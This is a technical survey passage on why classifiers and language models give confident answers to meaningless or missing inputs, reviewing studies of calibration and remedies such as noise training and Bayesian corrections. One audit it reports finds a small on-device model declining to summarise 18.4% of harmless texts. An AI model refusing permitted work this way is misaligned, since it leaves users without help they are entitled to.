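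The inputs also differ. A meaningless string belongs to none of a classifier's labels, so it tests the same claim as a random image. A question with a false premise, such as one about a person who never existed, can be answered correctly by pointing out the mistake. An ordinary hard question has an answer that the model may not have learned. A model could often give confident wrong answers to both kinds of question and still identify meaningless strings.

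### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, turned sensible inputs into meaningless ones by deleting words. They called the method input reduction. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted label $y$ for an input $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the same input without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

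$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

The procedure repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the others, for as long as the prediction stays the same. Calculating importance exactly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated the importance of all the words at once from the gradient, which selected the same words. They also tried deleting words that were not quite the least important, to find even shorter remainders.

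The researchers tested three models of the time. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither (SNLI), and one answered questions about photographs (VQA). They shortened the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact.

Removing words left an average of 2.3 in SQuAD questions, 1.5 in SNLI hypotheses and 2.3 in VQA questions. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", while the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph gave different places for two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", which made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed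 near 90%.

Feng and colleagues gave people examples that the models had answered correctly. The models gave the same answers after the reduction, so their accuracy on these examples stayed at 100%.

| Task | People's accuracy on full inputs | On reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
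| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. People also saw each original beside two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random. They preferred the input reduction version only 42% to 62% of the time.

However, the shortened inputs were not complete nonsense. People's accuracy on the three kinds of reduced SNLI example averaged 47%, whereas someone who ignored the shortened sentence would average about 33%. The intact half of the input also provides clues. The one-word question "flower?" might well be about colour when it accompanies a photograph of a flower, and the model answered "yellow" with 82% confidence.

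Feng and colleagues attribute the confidence to training that never requires a model to be unsure about such inputs, and they compare the reduced inputs with Goodfellow and colleagues' "rubbish class" examples. Input reduction, like the search that left 5% of a photograph's pixels, shows that models can be confident about near-nonsense close to real data, but not how common such cases are among all inputs. The film-review classifier's confidence in strings of mostly unrelated words is better evidence of how common they are. Both results concern models that cannot decline to answer.

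### Random prompts for current chat models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, gave automatically generated prompts to ten open-weight models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To generate each prompt, they drew a random point from a Gaussian distribution and used fixed random matrices to convert it into one point per prompt position in another language model's token embedding space. They then filled each position with the token nearest to its point. Nothing in this procedure makes neighbouring tokens fit together.

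Eshra and colleagues wanted to know how often such prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output. Because this can be rare, they work in stages. They keep the fraction $p_0$ of prompts with the most extreme output, produce random variations that are at least as extreme as the current cut-off, and raise the cut-off again. If $m-1$ stages are complete and $n$ of the current $N$ prompts pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is

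$$\hat{p} = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

For example, if each of three stages keeps a tenth of the prompts and 30 of the last 100 pass, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. Like the Wang-Landau sampler, the method searches for rare cases while also estimating how rare they are. It found severe cases in every model, and their probabilities varied widely between models and between ways of generating prompts.

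The length of an answer doesn't measure the model's confidence. A model could write thousands of words about how little it understands a prompt, or give a short, confident answer to gibberish. Results for text classifiers don't establish whether the claim about random images holds for current chatbots. To test that, researchers would need to give chatbots random strings, let them decline to answer, and record how often they answer anyway and how confidently.

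### Image questions without the image

Models that accept both text and images offer a closer comparison, because researchers can remove the image or replace it with something meaningless. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying any image. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

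Here "confident" means only that the answer contained no sign of uncertainty, which is a looser test than any numerical measure. The question also makes sense without the image and can contain enough information to answer correctly. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Part of that accuracy comes from guessing. A model that gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy but only 64% of its lead over random guessing.

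The benchmarks are another part of the explanation. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed every leading image model they compared it with, as well as the radiologists' average. The wording of the questions must therefore have contained cues to the answers, much as incidental pixels did for Carter and colleagues' image classifiers.

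Such cues can justify an answer, but they can't justify a description of an image that doesn't exist. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models fill the gap with images that would be likely in their training data. In symbols, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ becomes

$$\sum_v \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p(a \mid v, q),$$

where $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely the training data make image $v$ for that question. People tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, so the imagined image will too. This fits one of Asadi and colleagues' results. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent scans and skin photographs, with 200 repetitions per type of image, diseases were more common than normal findings and refusals combined.

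The paper also attributes the problem to training data in which images are never missing or mismatched. This explanation restates the earlier argument about the loss and remains a hypothesis. At least one of the five models tested gave the correct answer without the image on 46.1% of the questions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because at least one of five random guesses at a four-option question would be correct 76% of the time.

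In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question with its own image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, or a completely black one. The last three kinds were useless for answering the question and made up three quarters of the inputs. They report unqualified answers to useless images as a share of all inputs, so the figure cannot exceed 75%. Dividing it by 0.75 gives the share of useless images that got such an answer. The last column shows how often the same models accepted a useless image when the prompt asked them to classify it as related, unrelated or blank.

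| Model | Unqualified answers to useless images | Useless images accepted when asked to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 99.6% | 79.5% |

Black images are the closest of the useless images to random noise, and they made up about a third of the set. GPT-5.4 gave unqualified answers to at least about 90% of the black images, even assuming that all its qualified answers were to black images. The same calculation gives a minimum of only about 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures depend on another language model's judgement of whether the answers expressed uncertainty.

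The stronger models could usually identify a useless image when asked to, so they did not give unqualified answers just because they couldn't recognise one. Miah and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B's repeated answers to the same question varied more when the image was irrelevant. This variation separated relevant from irrelevant images with an AUROC of only 60.6%, so agreement between answers was a poor guide too.

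### Two models with nearly constant confidence

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited the public version of Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. On trivia and exam questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 70.1%. Of all its answers, 67.9% were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80. These figures imply an accuracy between about 29% and 32%.

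Pandey and colleagues measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The Apple model's AUROC was 47%, so its stated confidence did not help to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The same was true of the three other small models they tested, with AUROCs from 47% to 52%. The Apple model differed from them in having higher confidence relative to its accuracy.

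They also asked 110 questions with false premises. The Apple model declined or corrected the premise in 30.9% of cases and answered confidently in the other 69.1%. The other models answered confidently in 7.3% to 26.4% of cases. Since the Apple model's two figures sum to 100%, it stated high confidence every time it answered. The 69.1% is therefore just the rate at which it accepted a false premise, and asking for its confidence added no information. The model did refuse in other cases, declining to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts.

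The other models ran on remote servers rather than on a device, which may explain some of the differences. Pandey and colleagues didn't record the exact version of the Apple model, and updates may have changed its behaviour.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found even less variation in the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test, from March 2026, used a compressed version with 4-bit parameters. If the $n$ tokens of an answer have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each given the input and the tokens before it, the confidence is their geometric mean:

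$$(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

Confidence averaged 99.9% on 2,000 ordinary questions about photographs, while accuracy was 55.6%. The true accuracy may be higher, because a correct synonym of the expected answer could count as wrong. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, so no threshold was useful.

Erol warns that short answers may be partly responsible, because a model trained to answer briefly can put nearly all its probability on one token whether or not that token is right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model also wrote 2,000 captions, and its reported accuracy and calibration error imply an average confidence of about 99.8% on those. That is surprisingly high, given how many ways there are to word a caption. Another model in the same study had confidences mostly between 37% and 63% on captions.

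The software may have caused this. Engineers often divide the logits by a very small temperature to make answers repeatable. If the software records probabilities after this step, the confidence in each answer will be close to 100%, whatever the network's original output. The result is therefore good evidence that the recorded confidence was useless in this set-up, but weak evidence about the network itself. It also doesn't concern nonsense inputs, since the photographs and questions were real.

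### Why other studies find a link with accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong positive link between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Across 11 models and six question sets, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One study's most careful test of model confidence used questions about lifespan. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model had to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official mortality tables. Confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true probability did. From the 1-year range to the 20-year range, average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose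 from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, measured confidence using token probabilities. They let nine models reason about multiple-choice questions, added the words "So, the answer is", and rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1. For some models, this confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

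| Study | Models | Measure | Questions | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | Four small models | Stated confidence | Trivia and exams | AUROC 47% to 52% |
| Erol | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed | Token probability | Photographs | None, nearly constant |
| Ozaki and colleagues | Nine models | Answer-letter probability after reasoning | Multiple choice | AUROC 50% to 73% |
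| Michael and colleagues | Five reasoning models | Stated confidence | Lifespan | Correlation 0.94 |
| Michael and colleagues | Six chat models | Stated confidence | Lifespan | Correlation 0.48 |

The choice of model explains some of the differences. The last two rows use the same questions and measure, but the link is much stronger for models trained to reason at length before answering. Those models were also far larger than the one on Apple's devices.

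The lifespan questions make it easier to find a link between confidence and the chance of being right. They range from very hard to easy, and their difficulty is clear from the wording, since a guess is more likely to be right within 20 years than within one. The wording of a trivia question doesn't show its difficulty in this way. The correlation also compares confidence with a known probability, whereas the AUROC compares it with single right or wrong answers, which depend partly on luck. The correlation of 0.94 and the AUROC of 73% are therefore not on the same scale.

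A model's calibration error on the same questions can depend on how its confidence is measured. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on one set of exam questions. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.9% when the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters, and 41.4% when they used the percentages the model stated. Letter probabilities sum to 1, so over four options they average 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. For stated confidence, the researchers asked about each option separately, so the model could give all four a high percentage. With stated percentages, the chat version of Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 67.6%, about what it would get by stating 93% for every option.

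Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models they compared. Unlike the other study, they asked for the probabilities of all the options at once and rescaled them if they didn't sum to 1, which keeps several options from each getting a probability near 1.

They also identified a problem with token probabilities that may explain some of Ozaki and colleagues' low AUROCs. If a model ends its reasoning by naming C as the answer, the next token will almost certainly be C, so its probability will be high whether or not C is correct.

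Training can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points. The models also stated confidence 18 points higher, on average, when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. High stated confidence can thus depend on who appears to have given the answer, which is unrelated to whether the question makes sense.

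### How often deployed systems receive nonsense

None of these experiments measures how often users or sensors send meaningless input to a deployed system. Miah and colleagues chose to make three quarters of their images useless, and they note that the rate of unsupported answers in deployment depends on how common such images are. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as rates of real-world failure. The audit of the Apple model used fixed lists of questions, not requests from users.

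Asadi and colleagues mention two ordinary reasons an image might be missing, a failed upload and a user forgetting to attach it, but they don't say how often either happens. The experiments also don't show how often sensors are faulty, files are the wrong type or text is corrupted.

The missing rate, how often useless images arrive, matters more than the differences between the leading models. Suppose a service receives a million image questions a day and one in 10,000 comes with a useless image. At the rates Miah and colleagues measured, GPT-5.4 would answer about 97 of those questions without qualification each day, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76. If one image in 100 were useless, the numbers would be about 9,700 and 7,600.

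Operators could estimate the rate from their logs, but they would need large samples. Finding no useless images among 30,000 requests would show only that they probably make up less than one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues note the same difficulty with a method OpenAI uses to estimate how often its models misbehave on realistic prompts: the method becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare. User complaints would miss many cases, because a fluent description of an absent image gives no sign that the upload failed.

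## Trials of remedies

The usual training loss has no term for nonsense inputs, so the most direct remedy is to add one. Hein and colleagues did this in the same paper as their theorem on ReLU networks. They chose a distribution of noise images, $p_{\text{out}}$, that practically never produces a real image, and trained networks to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim p_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Bigr].$$

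The first part of the training loss is the cross-entropy on the training examples. The second is the average logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes, this average is 0 at 100% confidence and falls to its minimum of −2.3 when every class gets a probability of 10%. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, so half of the images in each training batch were noise.

Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by uniform sampling. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast back to the full range. The results look like cloudy patches, which uniform sampling almost never produces.

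Ordinary networks had average confidences between 46% and 83% on this noise. Training with the extra term lowered the average to 10.0% for the ten-class networks and 1.0% for CIFAR-100, the lowest values possible. However, when the researchers searched near each noise image for an input with higher confidence, they usually found one. A worst-case version of the loss includes that search in the training:

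$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim p_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - Z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum runs over all images $u$ whose pixel values are each within $\epsilon = 0.3$ of those of $Z$. Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a deep network, so Hein and colleagues approximated it with 40 gradient steps of 0.0075 per pixel, just enough to reach the limit. The test used 200 steps. The table gives the average confidence after the 200-step search, and its last column lists the test errors for the three kinds of training in the same order.

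| Training data | Ordinary training | Noise term | Worst-case term | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% | 0.51%, 0.74%, 0.66% |
| SVHN | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% | 3.53%, 3.50%, 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 8.87%, 8.87%, 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 31.97%, 32.74%, 32.24% |

With the simple noise term, a search could still find nonsense inputs that the network classified confidently on every dataset except MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained network had failed in a similar way after one gradient step. The worst-case term remained effective under search on all four datasets. Neither term had much effect on accuracy. The largest increase in error was 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the sampling error of about 0.66 points in the difference between the two error rates. The main drawback of the worst-case term is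 the added computation, since every batch requires a 40-step search.

The test search started from the same kind of noise as the training search and had the same limit on pixel changes, so its results are good evidence about inputs near that noise but weaker evidence about other nonsense inputs.

### Nonsense that the training left out

Hein and colleagues also tested the networks on real images from other datasets, none of which they had used in training.

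| Network | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Noise term | Worst-case term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Photographs of classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |

The benefit carried over to images that differ greatly from the training data, but hardly at all to images that resemble it. This fits Pearce and colleagues' account of shared features. If a CIFAR-100 photograph contains the textures and shapes a network uses to recognise its own classes, learning to be unsure about cloudy noise does not change the network's response to them.

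The researchers also repeated their experiment with unblurred uniform noise, scaled up and clipped to the permitted range. After ordinary training, nearly all the clipped images got more than 95% confidence. After worst-case training, the share was 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN. The SVHN classifier was therefore still confident about nonsense that the training had missed. The MNIST result is less informative than it looks, because the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence had risen to $3 \times 10^{15}$, and an image scaled up that much turns completely white when clipped.

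Training on noise can greatly reduce the share of the input space that gets confident predictions. But even if a classifier gave low confidence to all of 10,000 new uniform draws, nearly all the remaining confident inputs could still be nonsense, because legible images are so rare by the counting argument in the first section.

### A noise class and outlier exposure

Adding a separate output for noise addresses a different cause, which is that the probabilities of the real classes must sum to 1. An ordinary ten-class network can give every class a low probability only by making all ten logits nearly equal. With an eleventh output for noise, a large noise logit is enough to lower the other ten probabilities. If the noise logit is 5 and the other ten are 0, noise gets 94% of the probability.

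Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an extra class for noise images. They used twelve subsets of the training photographs and trained on each with and without five noise images per photograph. The noise class raised accuracy on real photographs by 0.24 to 4.65 points for eleven of the subsets and lowered it by 0.25 points for the other. The classifiers assigned at most about 5 in 10,000 test photographs to the noise class. So a noise class need not reduce accuracy on real photographs, at least for small classifiers like these, which got no more than about 71% right.

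Accuracy depended on the kind of noise Fan and Yezzi used. It fell with images of a single solid colour, and with a mixture of Gaussian noises with different averages, spreads and grain sizes. They explain the result for the mixture by saying that its images form separate clusters, while networks tend to give each class one connected region. This would make it difficult to put every kind of nonsense into one class. They did not measure confidence on noise, so their results show how the remedy affects accuracy but not whether it works. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a network with an added class for fooling images rejected those in its training set, but on MNIST new searches still found images that fooled it.

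Outlier exposure replaces the artificial noise with a large collection of unrelated real images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed it at about the same time as Hein and colleagues developed their noise term, which is similar. The choice of outliers depends on which inputs matter. Real photographs are more like what a deployed classifier might receive by mistake, but they cover a negligible part of the input space, while noise covers most of it. The CIFAR-10 results show that training on noise may not help with unfamiliar photographs.

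In the penalty used by Hein and colleagues, the derivative with respect to the top logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the confidence. At 99.99% confidence this is 0.0001, so the images on which the network is most overconfident barely affect training. An alternative penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a uniform target. Its derivative is $p - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is about 0.9 at the same confidence, so these images affect training strongly. The difference may matter little if noise is present from the first batch, since training then keeps the network from becoming certain about it.

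### Noise before the real data

A team led by Se-Bum Paik at KAIST, a South Korean university, tried training networks on noise first. According to NDTV's *AI Model Finally Learns To Say "I'm Not Sure"*, their 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* identifies random initialisation, the state from which engineers normally start training, as a possible fundamental cause of overconfidence. The Korean newspaper 경향신문 reports in *‘세종대왕 맥북 사건’ 이런 황당 답변 없도록···카이스트가 개발한 새 AI 학습법* that randomly initialised networks can give confident answers to arbitrary inputs before they have learned anything.

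The remedy is a short warm-up on random noise, which brings the network's confidence close to chance before the usual training on real data. Both news reports say that warmed-up networks are less confident about unfamiliar data, but neither gives figures for the size of the effect or for accuracy. After the warm-up, the loss no longer has a term for noise, so nothing requires confidence on noise to stay low. It may stay low if training on real data leaves those outputs mostly unchanged, but this has to be measured. Hein and colleagues' theorem holds for almost any parameters, so a warmed-up ReLU network still becomes confident far enough from the origin.

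### Averaging over uncertain weights

The Bayesian network that Grezes trained on digits combined the predictions of many sets of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to change a network's behaviour far from the data.

They use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the single set of weights with a bell curve centred on it. In each direction, the width of the curve depends on how quickly the loss rises when the weights move that way. If the training data say little about some combination of weights, the loss rises slowly and the curve is wide. Each input then has a range of possible logits, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. In a two-class network, the average probability of the favoured class is approximately

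$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}.$$

A mean logit of 5 gives 99.3% confidence with no uncertainty, 90.5% with a logit variance of $v = 10$, and 68.7% with $v = 100$. The correction never changes the sign of the logit, so in the two-class case it doesn't change the predicted classes or the accuracy.

Far from the data, the input is in a region where the network is affine. If the input is multiplied by $\alpha$, $m$ eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and $v$ in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The square root then also grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so $z$ approaches a constant. Ignoring added constants, for $m = 5$ and $v = 10$ at the starting point,

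$$\frac{5\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + 10\pi\alpha^2/8}} \;\to\; \frac{5}{\sqrt{10\pi/8}} \approx 2.52,$$

which corresponds to 92.6% confidence. Without the correction, the confidence would approach 100%.

The limit is always below 1 but can be close to it. Kristiadi and colleagues' general bound on $z$ for the last-layer method is $\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}$, where $\mu$ contains the trained last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the bell curve in its narrowest direction. If the length of $\mu$ is 10 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, the bound on $z$ is about 160, which rules out almost no level of confidence.

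The theory covers two classes, but the researchers also tested the method on networks with more than two, approximating the average by sampling sets of weights. They made noise images by drawing pixel values uniformly and multiplying them by 2,000, which put nearly all the values far above the permitted maximum. The first figure in each table cell is the average confidence on this noise, and the second is the average confidence on ordinary test images.

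| Training data | No correction | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0%, 99.2% | 99.9%, 98.4% | 55.6%, 92.9% |
| SVHN | 98.7%, 98.5% | 27.5%, 93.2% | 62.4%, 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 97.1% | 17.4%, 92.8% | 61.8%, 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5%, 81.2% | 5.9%, 74.6% | 37.1%, 73.4% |

The last-layer method worked well on three datasets but failed on MNIST, where a limit below 1 evidently still allowed 99.9% confidence. It is fast, taking 23 seconds to fit for CIFAR-10 and raising the time to classify the test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The all-layer method took 151 seconds to classify the same test set. Both methods lower confidence on real images, which is a fault if the network was well calibrated before.

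The gains on unscaled images were smaller. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method reduced average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4% because confidence on familiar photographs also fell. Unscaled static isn't an independent test here, because Kristiadi and colleagues had already used it to choose the overall width of the bell curve, balancing low confidence on static against a good fit to labelled images.

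### An unlimited supply of ReLU units

*Being Bayesian* leaves some overconfidence at infinity because the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the standard deviation grow faster. With a single input value $x$, imagine ReLU units that switch on at regular intervals from the origin outwards, each with a random slope that averages zero. A unit that switches on at $c$ adds variance in proportion to $(x - c)^2$ once $x$ has passed it. A larger $x$ increases the contribution of the active units and also activates more of them. With infinitely many closely spaced units, the total is

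$$s^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{s^2 x^3}{3},$$

where $s^2$ sets the scale. For images, the researchers place such units on both sides of the origin and average over the $D$ pixel values, which gives an added variance of $k(x) = \frac{s^2}{3D}\sum_i |x_i|^3$. They never have to build the units, because this formula is all the method needs. The mean logit stays the same, and $v$ becomes $v + k$.

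Along a ray, the variance now grows in proportion to $\alpha^3$ and $z$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The confidence therefore approaches 50% with two classes and $1/K$ with $K$. An invented example with $m = 5$, $v = 10$ and $k = 0.01$ at the starting point shows how slowly this can happen:

| Scaling factor $\alpha$ | No correction | Bayesian correction | With added units |
|---|---|---|---|
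| 1 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 92.6% | 52.0% |

The method removes the overconfidence at infinity, but in images every $|x_i|$ is at most 1, so the added variance is at most $s^2/3$. If black is the origin, the average of $x_i^3$ is 1/4 for static and about 0.1 for a typical MNIST digit, so the added variance is only about two and a half times as large for static as for a digit. No choice of $s$ can make it overwhelming for static and negligible for digits.

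A remedy can reduce confidence within the input range without reducing it at great distances. Hein and colleagues' worst-case training left the median scaling factor for CIFAR-100 at 9.9, so the network became confident as close to the origin as before. But the training reduced the share of clipped images with high confidence from 99.8% to zero.

Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method has little effect near the data. But an image can be close to the training data in pixel space and far from it in a hidden layer, so they also add the same kind of variance based on the activations in each hidden layer. The next table gives the FPR95, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, after they tuned the scales using blurred noise.

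| Training data | No correction | Last-layer Bayesian | With added units in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

These results are better than those of the last-layer correction alone, but the method's proof does not explain them because it covers only the limit. The size of the improvement depends on what the hidden layers distinguish. On CIFAR-100, the detector still accepts most unfamiliar images. Tuning with noise also made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse. Tuning with small ImageNet photographs instead of noise improved detection further but harmed calibration more, probably because one scale per layer cannot produce high variance for unfamiliar photographs and low variance for similar familiar ones.

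### Units with limited reach

Grezes changed the units themselves. A ReLU unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary, however far away. A Finite Gaussian Neuron multiplies an ordinary unit's output by a bump around a centre $c$:

$$y = \varphi\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr)\, \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\varphi$ is the ordinary activation function and $\sigma$ sets the reach. The output approaches zero far from the centre. In later layers, Grezes also multiplies it by the largest bump value from the previous layer, so that an input out of reach of the whole first layer cannot become active again.

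Unlike an RBF network, this kind can start from an existing classifier. Grezes kept the weights of the digit network described earlier, which gave most random and shuffled images more than 50% confidence. He added bumps wide enough to leave its answers on digits unchanged, and this lowered its confidence on random images even before retraining. He then retrained the network for one pass through the data with a tiny penalty on $\sigma^2$, which shrank the bumps as far as fitting the digits allowed. Almost every random or shuffled image then got 10% confidence, while accuracy on the validation digits stayed at about 97%. The training data included no noise images.

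The retrained network still accepted most handwritten letters, so the region of inputs it accepts extends well beyond digits. Grezes also converted a network that recognises 30 spoken words. After one pass of retraining, it still gave confident answers to white noise within the normal range of sound values, but none to white noise from a range a million times larger. After 21 passes, it gave practically no confident answers to noise from either range. All versions, including the original, were between 84% and 86% accurate on the test recordings.

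He did not search for confident inputs near the noise. Such a search would need care, because the bumps are almost flat far from their centres, and a gradient search that starts there can get stuck even if confident nonsense exists elsewhere.

### Guarantees over a whole region

A search gives only a lower bound on the highest confidence in a region, since a better search might find a higher value. A guarantee requires an upper bound that holds for every input in the region. Proving that a ten-class network's top logit never exceeds any other by more than $\ln(9/4)$, or 0.81, is enough to guarantee that its confidence stays at or below 20%.

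One standard way to prove this is to calculate limits layer by layer. If every pixel lies between two known values, one can find the largest and smallest possible value of each weighted sum, pass these through the ReLU units and repeat for the next layer. The limits are valid but often far too wide, because no single image pushes every unit to its limit at once.

Even with exact limits, it is hard to keep confidence low throughout a cube around a noise image. The invented linear classifier has 3,072 weights with an average magnitude of 0.016. If every pixel can vary by 0.3, as in Hein and colleagues' tests, the logit can change by $0.3 \times 0.016 \times 3{,}072 \approx 14.7$ in either direction. Keeping the confidence at or below 60% throughout the cube would require weights at least 36 times smaller. With weights that small, a classifier that is undecided about plain grey couldn't give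 any image more than about 66% confidence. A linear classifier therefore can't combine this guarantee with confident answers to real photographs. To do both, a deep network must distinguish noise from photographs more sharply than a linear one can.

Covering the MNIST input space would also take too many cubes. A cube with sides of 0.6 fills at most $0.6^{784}$ of the space, so at least $10^{174}$ would be needed. A practical guarantee therefore has to cover a large region with a single formula.

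Hein and colleagues have such a formula for RBF networks. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ for all inputs whose distance from the nearest training example is at least

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}}.$$

With $K = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $A = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, this distance is 11.8. Uniform noise typically lies about 16 units from an MNIST digit, so the guarantee would cover practically all uniform draws from the permitted range. However, as Goodfellow and colleagues found, networks with such local responses tend to be less accurate.

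A more flexible approach leaves the classifier alone and adds an estimate of how likely the input itself is. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the estimated density of real data at $x$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of nonsense, and suppose both kinds of input are equally common. If nonsense should get $1/K$ for each class, Bayes' rule limits the combined confidence to

$$\frac{r(x) + 1/K}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

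even if the classifier itself is 100% confident. Where $r(x)$ is at most 0.01, a ten-class system stays below 11%. To certify a region, one then needs only an upper bound on $r$ there, which is easy to calculate for a simple density such as a sum of bell curves.

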